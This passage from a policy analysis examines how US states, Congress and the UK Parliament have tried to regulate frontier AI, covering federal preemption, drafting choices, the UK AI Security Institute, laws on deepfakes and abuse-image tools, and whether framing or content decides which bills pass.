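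Critics also doubted that the distinction between regulating development and regulating use would survive in court. A state that forbids chatbots to simulate emotional dependence in children seems to be regulating use. But a company could argue that the law regulates development, because the company can comply only by training the model differently. If courts accepted that argument, the freeze would apply to many of the chatbot laws that Republican states had just passed.

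House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it. The signatories are under 3% of all state legislators, but at least 15 of the 42 states must have had Republican trifectas, because only 27 states did not have one. Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption in the FRONTIER Act, whose section 9(b) covers only new duties on developers in three areas. On 19 November, with Democrats about to take the House, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws would remain in force and only weaker ones would be preempted. That would answer Carson's objection, though someone would have to decide which of two laws is stricter.

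### Drafting a law to withstand these threats

A savings clause preserves certain laws that a statute would otherwise override. State drafters don't write the federal statute that will contain the most important savings clauses, but they can design laws to fit the exceptions that federal proposals keep repeating. The Cruz–Blackburn compromise, section 8 of Trump's order and the FRONTIER Act all exempted child protection in some form. The June draft and the FRONTIER Act also exempted rules on using AI. A sponsor could therefore put duties on the company that operates a chatbot instead of the one that trains the model. This would give up much of the law's value against catastrophic risk. Congress also hasn't enacted these exceptions and could limit them, as the "undue burden" test did.

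State bills can include a related clause that accepts compliance with a federal rule in place of the state's own. This weakens the argument that state and federal law conflict, and it makes the bill easier to defend to colleagues who want a national standard. However, a weak federal rule could replace a strong state one unless the state keeps the final decision on whether to accept the federal rule, as California did for incident reports.

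Severability clauses tell a court to keep the rest of a law if it strikes down one part. They take almost no effort to add, and a bill like HB 286, which combined safety plans with child protection, would have needed one. They don't help against a federal statute that preempts every part, or against a Commerce list that includes the whole law. Colorado's pause covers notices and corrections of false data as well as the disputed discrimination duty, because Weiser agreed to suspend everything. Passing the duties as separate acts gives stronger protection, since an opponent has to challenge each one. But a popular provision can then no longer bring votes to an unpopular one in the same bill, as farm data protections probably did in Nebraska.

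The choice between regulating conduct and regulating speech is harder. A duty to publish a safety plan is easier to pass than a ban on releasing a dangerous model, as New York's RAISE Act showed, but it is open to the compelled speech objection in Trump's order. A state could reduce that legal risk by having companies report confidentially to a state agency and publish only basic facts. The public and outside researchers would then learn less, and would have to trust the agency to read the reports.

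Describing what a law regulates as conduct doesn't settle a free speech challenge either. Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, with penalties of $500,000 per violation, and xAI sued in July 2026, arguing that the ban restricts speech by its content. A federal judge refused to block the law in September. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he relied mainly on the company's three-month delay in suing and found no irreparable harm, without discussing whether the free speech claim was likely to succeed. xAI has appealed. The ruling suggests that states benefit from bringing a law into force soon after it is signed. Minnesota's law was in force about three months after its governor signed it, while Colorado's long postponements gave opponents two years to organise. But companies need some time to comply, and they can fairly complain if a law takes effect too soon.

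Copying another state's text weakens the complaint that state laws form a patchwork, and makes it harder to argue that the law burdens interstate commerce. That constitutional argument was already difficult because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California pork law that mainly affected farmers in other states. States with the same text can also share legal research and cite each other's court victories, although a defeat for one becomes a precedent against all of them. Congress can still override matching laws. The June draft would have federalised the three frontier laws together, and their similarity made a single federal replacement easier to write.

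Most of these laws let only the attorney general enforce them. Businesses prefer this and it helps a bill pass, but it also gives opponents a single official to sue or bargain with. Weiser could suspend Colorado's law by agreement, and a state could likewise agree not to enforce its law in exchange for a federal grant. If the people a law protects can sue companies themselves, neither deal stops every case. Private suits are also much harder for a company to block in advance, because it doesn't know who will bring them. But the right to sue is often the first thing a hostile legislature removes, and small firms have reason to fear weak claims that cost more to fight than to settle. A sponsor who can't get a broad right to sue might allow suits only for serious injuries, or let local prosecutors enforce the law alongside the attorney general.

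## The United Kingdom

Parliament in Westminster makes nearly all of Britain's technology law, so nobody has to defend a state AI law against the national government. The prime minister's party usually has a majority in the House of Commons, and the House gives government business priority on most days. Ministers can therefore give an AI bill they dislike no time, and they seldom need to vote it down. Three prime ministers held office between 2023 and December 2026, and none introduced a bill on frontier AI. Parliament still banned some harmful uses of AI, and some tools built for them, through bills on data and crime.

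### Ways round the government's timetable

An MP or peer who isn't a minister can introduce a private member's bill. The Commons sets aside only 13 Fridays a session for these bills, and an opponent can often kill one by talking until the sitting ends. Few become law without ministers' help. A bill that fails can still be useful as a published draft that a sponsor later turns into an amendment.

Amending a government bill is more promising because ministers want that bill to pass. The best place to do this is the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber, where no party has a majority and any peer can move an amendment and have it debated. The amendment has to relate to the bill's subject, so sponsors look for bills that cover a broad subject. If the Commons rejects a Lords amendment, the bill goes back and forth until the two Houses agree. Peers usually give way to elected MPs, but they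 can delay the bill, and ministers sometimes offer a concession to avoid that.

Ministers also add AI clauses to bills on other subjects. The Crime and Policing Bill, which began with matters such as knife crime and antisocial behaviour, left the Lords in March 2026 with 532 amendments. The government had opposed only 27 of them, according to the House of Commons Library (2026), Parliament's research service. A sponsor will therefore usually do better by persuading a minister than by winning a vote against the government.

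### No new regulator, but a testing institute

Rishi Sunak's white paper of March 2023 gave existing regulators five principles to apply to AI in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way to contest decisions. Regulators had no legal duty to follow them. The approach made sense for medical devices or lending, where a regulator already knew the industry, but no regulator was responsible for companies that train general-purpose models.

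Sunak's government built expertise instead of passing a law. It put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute (AISI) that November. At a summit at Bletchley Park, leading labs agreed to let governments test their models, but the agreement was voluntary.

Labour kept the institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name of the institute's American counterpart, now CAISI. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute would concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office.

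The institute changed less than its new name suggested. Kyle said its existing work would continue, and he announced no cut in its staff or budget. The budget remained in the tens of millions of pounds a year, several times what Congress gave CAISI. A few months later AISI launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, so it was still concerned that models might escape human control. It remained part of a government department, and a minister could still close it without asking Parliament.

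AISI has no power to make a lab cooperate. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, stressed this in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026). The committee praised AISI's research but wrote that it "is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or hear about incidents, or that anyone will act if AISI thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees.

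### What became of Labour's promise

The King's Speech, which opens each session of Parliament, sets out the government's plans for legislation. In the first one under Keir Starmer, in July 2024, the government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, as Edwards and Bond reported in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. This wording committed the government to very little, and none of the bills listed alongside it was about frontier AI.

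Kyle was more definite that November, when he said he would legislate within a year to make the labs' voluntary testing agreements binding. By the summer of 2025 he had put the bill off until the next session.

That session began on 13 May 2026, while Starmer was still prime minister. The King's Speech announced 37 bills but no plans for further AI regulation, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *UK Regulatory Outlook* (2026). The promise of 2024 therefore lapsed without any minister having to withdraw it. One of the bills, the Regulating for Growth Bill, would relax existing rules so that firms could run controlled trials of AI products with fewer of the usual safeguards, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth*.

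Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer by Labour's autumn conference. He promised to put AI "centre stage" when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and to seek a global code. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said at the same conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers of the law firm CMS thought he was "overstating the position under English law". Owners may sue a developer who copies their material without a licence, but that is not a prohibition on training. Even if Narayan were right, a dangerous model would probably reach Britain online after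 an American or Chinese company had trained it abroad, where British copyright law mostly doesn't apply.

A few days later, on 12 October, ministers sounded readier to legislate. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quoted Narayan as promising to "legislate wherever necessary". The government would consider dealing with AI through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Starmer's ministers had carried over from the previous session. It was looking at how to identify and report serious incidents and near misses. It also wanted to protect hospitals and utilities against "loss of control", in which an AI system evades human oversight.

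Ministers then proposed a clause for that bill that would let them inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products, according to Elle Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. This came closer than anything else in two years to the binding rules Labour had promised. The bill was framed as a cybersecurity measure, and the clause attracted little attention. But inspections would happen only if a minister chose to use the power, whereas Labour had promised requirements that would apply to developers whether or not a minister acted.

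Pressure on the government grew in November, when the MPs' committee listed ten gaps in British law, including no mandatory incident reporting, no power to stop a release and inadequate protection for whistleblowers. Its proposals included a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm. On about 1 December, Burnham confirmed that a cyberattack that probably used AI had hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) reported that he set out four principles, including human control and independent verification, but did not commit to new laws.

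On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the clearest refusal to legislate, telling the BBC that a law to slow or regulate frontier AI could mean that Britain "lost access to the frontier models". He said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, and that no country could pass such a law on its own. Days earlier, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called for testing before release to become normal, according to Constantin (2026) in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*.

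### Would a British law cost Britain its access?

Reynolds's argument deserves more attention than Narayan's. Britain is a much smaller market than the United States or the European Union, and most leading developers are American or Chinese. A company that found a British rule too burdensome could release its model elsewhere first. The Guardian reported that officials also fear AISI would lose its early access to American models if Britain created a regulator. That access is valuable. For instance, AISI recently found that two OpenAI tools could break its hardest hacking test in five hours.

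The risk depends on what the law requires. A lab that already publishes a safety plan and reports incidents in California could do the same in Britain at little extra cost, so it would have no good reason to leave. A ban on release without British approval would deter labs more. Reynolds's objection is much stronger against mandatory testing than against transparency rules. His government hasn't proposed either one. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

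Britain can also lose access without passing any law. British users lost Anthropic's Fable 5 for more than two weeks in June 2026 because of the US Commerce Department's letter. Ministers could conclude from this either that they should avoid giving Washington or the labs another reason to cut Britain off, or that they are giving up safeguards for access they can't secure anyway.

### Lord Holmes's bill

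In November 2023 Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, tried to fill the gap with a private member's bill, the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill. It would have created an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators and look for gaps in their responsibilities. It would also have put principles much like the white paper's into law and required businesses using AI to appoint an officer responsible for its safe and fair use. Companies training models would have had to tell the authority what third-party data they had used.

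The Lords passed the bill in May 2024, although Sunak's government thought it premature. The Commons had not debated it when Parliament closed for the general election a few weeks later, so it lapsed. Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025, under Labour. The second version lapsed when the session ended in spring 2026, because a private member's bill can't carry over to the next session.

The bill lapsed because it had no government time, not because MPs voted against it, so its failure is weak evidence of how many would have supported it. Its duties were also broad enough that an employer using a simple screening tool would have needed a responsible officer. Obligations of this kind led to the failure of bills on high-risk AI in the United States. A bill limited to a few frontier developers would have had fewer opponents, but it would probably have lapsed too without government time.

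### Sexual deepfakes

Private members' bills did better as a source of amendments. In 2024 Baroness Owen, another Conservative peer, introduced one to make it a crime to create sexual images of someone without their consent. Sharing such images was already illegal. Ministers first wanted to wait for a bill of their own, but in early 2025 they agreed to add the offence to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was then before the Lords and mainly covered how organisations share data. The bill became law that June.

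The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. It goes further than the American TAKE IT DOWN Act, which doesn't punish someone who makes such an image and keeps it private. The British offence applies to the people who make or request the images, not to the companies whose models generate them.

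In Britain, as in Colorado, a law can be enacted long before it protects anyone. By early February 2026, users of X had spent weeks asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women and children in photographs. A British law against part of this had been enacted more than seven months earlier, but ministers hadn't brought it into force. The offences took effect on 6 February 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026).

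### Tools made to produce child abuse images

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 received Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval, on 29 April 2026. It targets child sexual abuse images and the tools for creating them. Section 72 makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" for creating such images, including a program or an online service. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A company can commit the offence, and so can a director who consented to it or deliberately ignored it.

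The offence covers a tool "made or adapted" for creating these images, such as an image model that someone has retrained on abuse material. It doesn't cover a general-purpose model whose weak filters allow it to produce them. Texas's HB 149 makes a similar distinction, but the British offence is easier to prosecute because it doesn't require proof of sole intent. A person found with such a tool has to prove that he didn't know what it was and had no reason to suspect it.

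Section 72 did not take effect at Royal Assent, so ministers have to choose a start date for this offence too.

The Act also lets ministers authorise AI developers and child protection groups to test whether models can produce child sexual abuse images. Previously, creating such an image was a crime even for a developer checking its model's safety, as Today's Family Lawyer explained in *Government launches effort to stop deep-fake child sexual abuse images at source*. When the government announced the change in November 2025, it cited the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse images. The foundation had found 92 AI abuse images of children under three in 2025, up from five the year before, according to *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), a press release from the technology department, DSIT.

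No developer has to use this permission. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns on children's safety online, tried to add a duty to assess the risk that a model could generate abuse images. The Lords rejected her amendment by 145 votes to 121 on 2 March 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). The amendment lost in the chamber where ministers are weakest, even though it is hard to think of a more sympathetic purpose for a duty on AI developers.

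### Chatbots after the Grok scandal

The Grok scandal exposed a gap in the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires online platforms to protect users from illegal content. The Act covered chatbots that search the web, produce pornography or let users share material with each other, but it did not cover most other images that chatbots generate. Ofcom, the communications regulator, acknowledged that it lacked the power to act against Grok's image tool, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026). PC Gamer's *'No platform gets a free pass'* (2026) reported that Starmer promised in February that no platform would get "a free pass".

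The government banned "nudification" tools and required platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours. For chatbots in general, it asked Parliament only for the power to write rules later. Kidron instead proposed making it a crime to supply a chatbot that produced certain content.

Her main amendment would have made it an offence to supply a chatbot that promoted terrorism or violence, threatened national security or encouraged activity that endangered the public, according to the official record, Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). It would also have been an offence to supply a chatbot without first assessing these risks, or to fail to reduce a risk the provider had found. The maximum sentence would have been five years. Related amendments covered content harmful to under-18s, including material that encourages suicide or eating disorders, according to the law firm RPC's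 *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026).

Kidron objected that the government's power didn't define a chatbot, dealt only with illegal content and gave parents nowhere to complain. Officials had told her they meant to narrow the power's scope later and couldn't guarantee that the final rules would cover generative AI. She also disliked giving one minister the power to rewrite an act that Parliament had debated for years. Lord Hanson replied for the government that ministers would consult before making rules and that Parliament could reject the rules.

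Kidron was right that a power protects nobody until a minister uses it. But the offence she proposed depended on what a chatbot produced, not on what its maker intended, so a company could have committed a crime through a single bad reply that it had tried hard to prevent. Tennessee's SB 1700 had much the same problem. The duty to assess risks was easier to defend and could have stood alone. Kidron offered to refine the wording with ministers.

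The Lords passed her amendment on 18 March by 203 votes to 148, with the Archbishop of Canterbury and eight other bishops in favour, according to Church in Parliament's *Votes* (2026). Later that day the Lords also approved the government's power, by 83 votes to 64.

On 14 April the Commons rejected Kidron's chatbot amendments without a separate vote, as Hansard shows, so no MP went on record against them. The government offered a progress report by the end of the year instead. Two days later Kidron asked the Lords to insist on the amendments. She complained of being "met with process, not action", while Hanson said ministers shared her aim and disagreed only about how best to achieve it. She lost by 115 votes to 121, according to the UK Parliament record. Her support had fallen by 88 votes in a month. Some peers had probably changed their minds about defying the Commons, and many others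 didn't vote.

The outcomes of the main AI proposals in the bill match the government's position in every case.

| Proposal | Who would have had to act | Government's position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on tools made for child abuse images | People and firms that make, hold or supply them | For | Law |
| Permission to test models for that risk | Nobody | For | Law |
| Duty to assess that risk | Developers | Against | Lost in the Lords |
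| Ban on nudification tools | People and firms that make or supply them | For | Law |
| Removal of intimate images within 48 hours | Platforms | For | Law |
| Crime of supplying a harmful or unassessed chatbot | Chatbot providers | Against | Passed the Lords, rejected by the Commons |
| Power to extend the Online Safety Act to chatbots | Nobody until ministers make rules | For | Law |

The new power, section 216A of the Online Safety Act, could eventually affect more companies than anything else in the table. It applies to any internet service capable of producing AI-generated content, and companies that break the Act can be fined up to 10% of their global revenue. But the power covers only illegal content and the use of AI for serious crimes, so it can't be used against material that is legal but harmful to children.

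Ministers have been slow to use it. On 8 December 2026 they opened a seven-week consultation on bringing more chatbots under the duties on illegal content, according to the digital and culture department's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (DCMS, 2026). The consultation will close in late January 2027, about a year after the Grok scandal, and ministers must then write the rules and put them to Parliament. Their progress report is due by 31 December, and they can meet that deadline by reporting that the consultation is under way.

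### How far Britain repeats the American pattern

The British laws resemble those that passed in Washington and in Republican-led states. Parliament penalised people who make abusive images and required platforms to remove some of those images, but put no safety duty on frontier developers. Testing for dangerous capabilities is voluntary in both countries. Child protection helped to justify several of the laws that passed, but Kidron's two proposals failed despite that argument because ministers opposed them. Her chatbot offence was also presented as a national security measure.

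British ministers don't call the danger a hoax, and no well-funded campaign has tried to unseat MPs who support AI rules. Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs sit on the committee that published the ten gaps. Opponents of a measure generally say they agree with its aim, then offer a consultation, a legal power or a report instead. Sponsors face delay more often than defeat, so they can try again but have no lost vote to campaign on.

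Britain also has no equivalent of the American fight over preemption. Westminster keeps most internet regulation to itself, and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland haven't tried to regulate frontier AI. British laws therefore avoid the lawsuits and funding threats that Colorado faced, but nobody else can act when the national government won't. California, New York and Illinois passed frontier AI laws while the federal government was hostile to regulation, and British users now benefit indirectly from the safety plans those states make labs publish.

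A British sponsor will usually need to find a government bill with a broad enough subject and then bargain for a firm commitment. The most valuable commitment may be a deadline. The Crime and Policing Act requires only a report on progress towards chatbot rules. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act became law the same week and lets ministers restrict children's access to online services. It is stricter because, according to Stephenson Harwood, it required a progress report by July 2026 and requires ministers to make regulations within 12 months of that report.

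## Whether the frame or the content decides

Most of the AI measures that became law under deregulatory coalitions had backers who cited child protection, national security or both. But most of these measures were also narrow and cost AI developers little, so the framing may not be why they passed. The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to delete files, for example, and Idaho's chatbot law shields the companies that train models. Legislators who voted for these measures may have liked the purpose, or may just have found little to object to in the duties.

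One way to separate these explanations is to compare measures that have the same purpose but impose different duties, or that impose the same duty for different purposes. No two bills match perfectly, and sponsors choose the frame they expect to work, so the result of each comparison has other possible explanations.

| What stays the same | Measure | Outcome | Companies | White House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
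| Duty: none, testing is voluntary | Testing for "safety", before the 2025 name changes | Ran in the US and UK | Leading labs took part | In favour under Biden |
| | Testing for "security", after them | Continued in both | More labs signed up in the US | In favour |
| Duty: publish safety plans | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, with no child plan | Law | Divided | Against state AI rules in general |
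| | Bills in Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska, with a child plan | Failed | Trade groups against in Utah and Tennessee | Against in Utah; helped amend Tennessee's |
| Purpose: protecting people, especially children, in Utah | HB 276, on sexual deepfakes | Law | Helped shape it | No known objection |
| | HB 438, on companion chatbots | Failed in the Senate | No clear position | No known objection |
| | HB 286, on frontier developers | Died in the House | TechNet against | Against |
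| Purpose: protecting children, in Nebraska | LB 525, on chatbots and farm data | Law | Google backed Idaho's similar law | No known objection |
| | LB 1083, on frontier developers | Died in committee | No opponents at the hearing | No known objection |
| Purpose: protecting children and abuse victims, in Congress | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Law | Large platforms such as Meta in favour | In favour |
| | GUARD Act, banning companion chatbots for minors | Not passed | No clear position | No known position |
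| Purpose: national security | Voluntary testing by CAISI | Continued | Five labs signed up | In favour |
| | GAIN AI Act, 2025 | Dropped | Nvidia against | Reportedly against |

### The same duty with a different purpose

Britain's AISI and America's CAISI both dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025 and went on testing models with the labs' consent. The new name may have protected the American office from Trump, who had just repealed Biden's AI order, but no office kept the old name under him, so there is no case to compare it with. In Britain the change was probably unnecessary, since Labour had no plan to close the institute.

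Biden's order also appealed to security, but its binding requirements ended while the voluntary agreements continued. This suggests that the testing programme survived more because it was voluntary than because of its name.

Many frontier bills share a core of duties with California's SB 53, which allows another comparison. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) listed six states where legislators were following California's lead. Bills in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah added a published plan for protecting children. If the frame decided whether a bill passed, these bills should have done better than bills without one. But the California and New York laws have no such plan, and all three bills in Republican trifectas failed.

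The child plans probably didn't cause those failures. Sponsors added them where they expected resistance, and none of the Republican trifectas on the list had a frontier bill without one. Illinois offers a fairer comparison because its legislators introduced frontier bills with and without child plans in the same session. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* lists the bill with a child plan, SB 3261, as introduced but not enacted. Illinois enacted a frontier law that year, apparently through another bill, so its Democratic majority didn't need a child plan to pass one.

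Tennessee's HB 1898 went furthest of the three Republican bills. The House passed it 94 to 0 on 16 April 2026, according to LegiScan. But the Senate had sent its own version back to committee the day before, and BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* (2026) lists that version as dead on 24 April. House members could have known the bill had little chance of becoming law, so the unanimous vote is weaker evidence of their support than it seems.

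### The same purpose with different duties

Three Republican bills in the same Utah session had similar purposes but very different duties. KSL's *Deadly AI relationships with children?* (2026) reported that Doug Fiefia said HB 286 and his chatbot bill, HB 438, "really come from the same place": AI was shaping children's lives before the rules had caught up. Ariel Defay told the House that her deepfake bill, HB 276, was important for protecting children.

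The bills fared worse the closer they came to regulating AI development. HB 276 passed the House 66 to 0 and the Senate 23 to 3, and Governor Cox signed it on 24 March, according to PolicyRisk's *H.B. 276* (2026). HB 438, which regulated companies that operate chatbots, fell three votes short in the Senate. HB 286, which covered the companies that train frontier models, never got a floor vote.

Two legislative leaders accepted the purpose of HB 286 but rejected the duties it imposed. House Speaker Mike Schultz told Deseret News (2026) that the bill "went well beyond protecting kids". Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore objected that it shaped a widely applicable technology instead of responding to a specific product. Cullimore did not oppose every duty on AI companies, since the Better Utah Institute records that he was the floor sponsor of HB 438.

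Other differences between the bills could also explain the results. Cabrera reported that Defay had worked out HB 276 with Utah's AI office and industry representatives, including how to avoid frivolous lawsuits. The White House opposed only HB 286. HB 438 is more informative because it failed even though it had a child protection frame, the backing of legislative leaders and no known White House opposition. PBS Utah's *What’s Next for Bills That Didn’t Pass the Legislature* (2026) attributes its defeat to concerns about some of its provisions.

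Nebraska provides a cleaner comparison because the White House isn't known to have objected to either bill. Senator Tanya Storer's LB 1083 would have required safety plans covering catastrophic risks and risks to children, with much the same thresholds as Utah's bill. The attorney general's office, the Nebraska Catholic Conference and a family group testified for it, and the Nebraska Legislature listed no opponents at the hearing. The bill still died in committee on 17 April, according to Legilist's *LB 1083* (2026). A week earlier, senators had passed the chatbot rules in LB 525 by 49 votes to 0.

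The two Nebraska bills suggest that a duty on frontier developers can fail in a Republican state even without open opposition. They don't prove that senators disliked the duty. LB 525 had the governor's support and protected farmers' data, while LB 1083 may have been a low priority in a short session. Storer has since proposed a study of what Nebraska should do about AI's risks to public safety.

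In Congress, the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the GUARD Act impose such different duties that their fates are weak evidence about the effect of the frame. Three other federal bills on children and chatbots are more alike. By August 2026, the KIDS Act, from the Kentucky Republican Brett Guthrie, had passed the House, while bills from Ted Cruz and the Democrat Ed Markey had only cleared committee, according to a tracker by Gluck and Fryc. In that tracker, the KIDS Act has by far the fewest kinds of chatbot provision. This fits the theory that content decides, although House leaders can also pass a bill much more easily than senators can.

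The national security measures only partly fit the theory that content decides. In 2025 CAISI's voluntary testing continued and the GAIN AI Act failed. This is consistent with the theory, because only the GAIN AI Act threatened a company's sales. But the chip bills of 2026 had the same security frame and imposed much stricter duties, and they got further. The main change was that Nvidia's opposition had weakened. A measure's content seems to matter largely because it determines who will fight the measure, and those opponents can become stronger or weaker without any change to the bill.

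### How wording affects voters

The best experiment on public preferences is in Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States and 2,029 in the United Kingdom. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals that differed in whether the aim was safety or innovation, whether government or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. The proposals varied independently of who was reading them, so Lundgren and Tallberg could estimate how much each feature changed people's choices.

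People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety first, about four times the effect of either other feature. People in Britain and the United States had some of the strongest preferences for safety, and the preference was nearly the same for proposals about AI at work, in policing and in war. Left-right ideology made no difference to which designs people preferred.

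These respondents cared more about a rule's purpose than about who would run it, while Utah's leaders accepted the purpose but objected to the duties. However, the experiment did not compare child protection, national security and a general appeal to safety with one another. It shows that people prefer safety to innovation as a goal, but not that relabelling a safety rule makes it more popular.

Ordinary polls offer some evidence on that question. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters about several kinds of AI oversight, giving arguments for and against. These are the closest to a comparison of "safety" with "security":

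| Question | Republicans in favour | Democrats in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Government tests of advanced models, focused on national security risks | 65% | 56% |
| A formal safety review of advanced models before release | 66% | 64% |
| Export controls on AI software and hardware for adversary nations | 72% | 61% |

The security wording did not increase support among Republicans, and Democrats supported it less. The questions also differed in other ways. The security question described work the Trump administration was already doing, which may have put Democrats off. The institute did not randomly assign the wordings, and the margin of error for each party is probably about seven points. The table is therefore weak evidence that calling a test "security" reduces Democratic support, but it counts against the idea that Republican voters need that word to support testing.

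Mentioning children may make little difference to views on preemption either. In 2025 Common Sense Media's *New poll finds widespread bipartisan support among Americans for commonsense AI laws* reported that 68% of Republicans thought Congress should not stop states from regulating AI because that could roll back protections for children. When the AI Policy Institute asked about preemption a year later without mentioning children, 67% of Republicans still wanted states to keep some authority, at least until Congress passed a law, and only 20% wanted to bar states from regulating AI. The polls asked different questions, so they can't isolate the effect of mentioning children, but they do show that opposition to preemption doesn't depend on it.

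Changing what a policy is compared with can have a larger effect. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes two questions about banning a local data centre. 57% chose the ban when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% did when the alternative came with mandatory safeguards. Getting colleagues to compare a bill with a harsher measure might therefore help its sponsor more than changing the bill's title.

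### Why public support did not save these bills

Most Republican voters want some regulation. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, 53% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats thought the government had done too little about AI, ScienceBlog reported. In a University of Maryland survey, 84% of Republicans favoured making AI programs pass a government test before use, after being given arguments for and against. Dean Ball, the lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, told Politico (*Poll*, 2026) that Republican voters were "not buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal outcome".

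But a legislator can oppose an AI bill without losing these voters. Polls measure whether people agree with a rule, but seldom whether they would vote against someone who blocked it. In the AI Policy Institute's sample, 81% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president. A Republican legislator who defies Trump over AI risks annoying the president's committed supporters to please voters who may care only a little about the bill.

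Polls also give legislators respectable reasons to oppose a bill. In a survey of Utah voters by the Sutherland Institute, a conservative think tank, 87% wanted some or heavy regulation of AI businesses. Yet 80% said that monitoring a child's use of AI was mainly the parents' job, and only 3% said it was the state government's, according to Deseret News. Supporters and opponents of HB 286 could both claim public support.

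Officeholders may also see the question differently from the people they represent. Lundgren and Tallberg found that highly educated, high-income respondents in managerial or professional jobs put less weight on safety than others did. The survey didn't sample legislators, but many fit that description, so a poll of all voters could overstate how much weight legislators put on safety.

Many of these bills never reached a vote that the public could judge. Utah's House postponed HB 286 without a recorded vote, and LB 1083 never left its committee, so voters who supported either bill had no list of legislators to hold responsible.

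### Other explanations

Justin Haskins of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that HB 286 should have suited conservatives. The bill created no new agency, gave trial lawyers no right to sue over safety violations, and left technical design to the companies. Its failure is evidence against several popular explanations for why measures survive.

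Hardly any of the American bills, whether they passed or failed, would have created a new agency, so the absence of one can't explain much about which bills passed. Sponsors may still have learned that a bill must avoid creating an agency to pass. If so, they may be more cautious than voters, since the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reported that voters in political battlegrounds overwhelmingly favoured a federal AI agency.

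Enforcement by existing officials also doesn't distinguish the measures that passed from those that failed. Prosecutors and the FTC enforce the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and attorneys general enforce the chatbot laws in Idaho and Nebraska. But Utah's attorney general would have enforced HB 286, and the state's consumer protection division would have enforced HB 438. Criminal penalties for individuals may help a measure survive, because legislators in both parties are used to them and AI companies have little reason to object.

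Visible victims helped the TAKE IT DOWN Act but did not save HB 286 or HB 438, and California passed SB 53 without any. Victims can get a bill a hearing and make legislators uncomfortable voting against it, but leaders can still decline to schedule the vote.

Low cost to large developers explains more. It fits the laws in Idaho, Nebraska and California, and the GAIN AI Act's first defeat. HB 286 is again the exception, since the companies it covered already had most of the same duties in California. The CCIA (2026) objected to Tennessee's similar bill for a different reason, arguing that inconsistent state laws would be hard to comply with. A company may therefore oppose a rule that costs it little because it fears that many other states will add their own.

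White House opposition was probably close to decisive against HB 286, and may have been against Florida's AI bill of rights. But HB 438 and LB 1083 failed without it. Tennessee's HB 1898 failed even though its text reflected the White House feedback described in StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026). A bill that satisfies the White House still faces its local opponents.

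Utah's distinction between regulating the use of AI and regulating its development best fits the record of Republican states. The CCIA made the same distinction in Tennessee, arguing that safety features for children belong in finished products rather than in the underlying models. The distinction accounts less well for the failure of HB 438 in Utah's Senate, since that bill regulated use. It is also better at describing what legislators did than at explaining why, because White House pressure and industry lobbying both push them towards regulating use.

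### Does reframing distort a measure?

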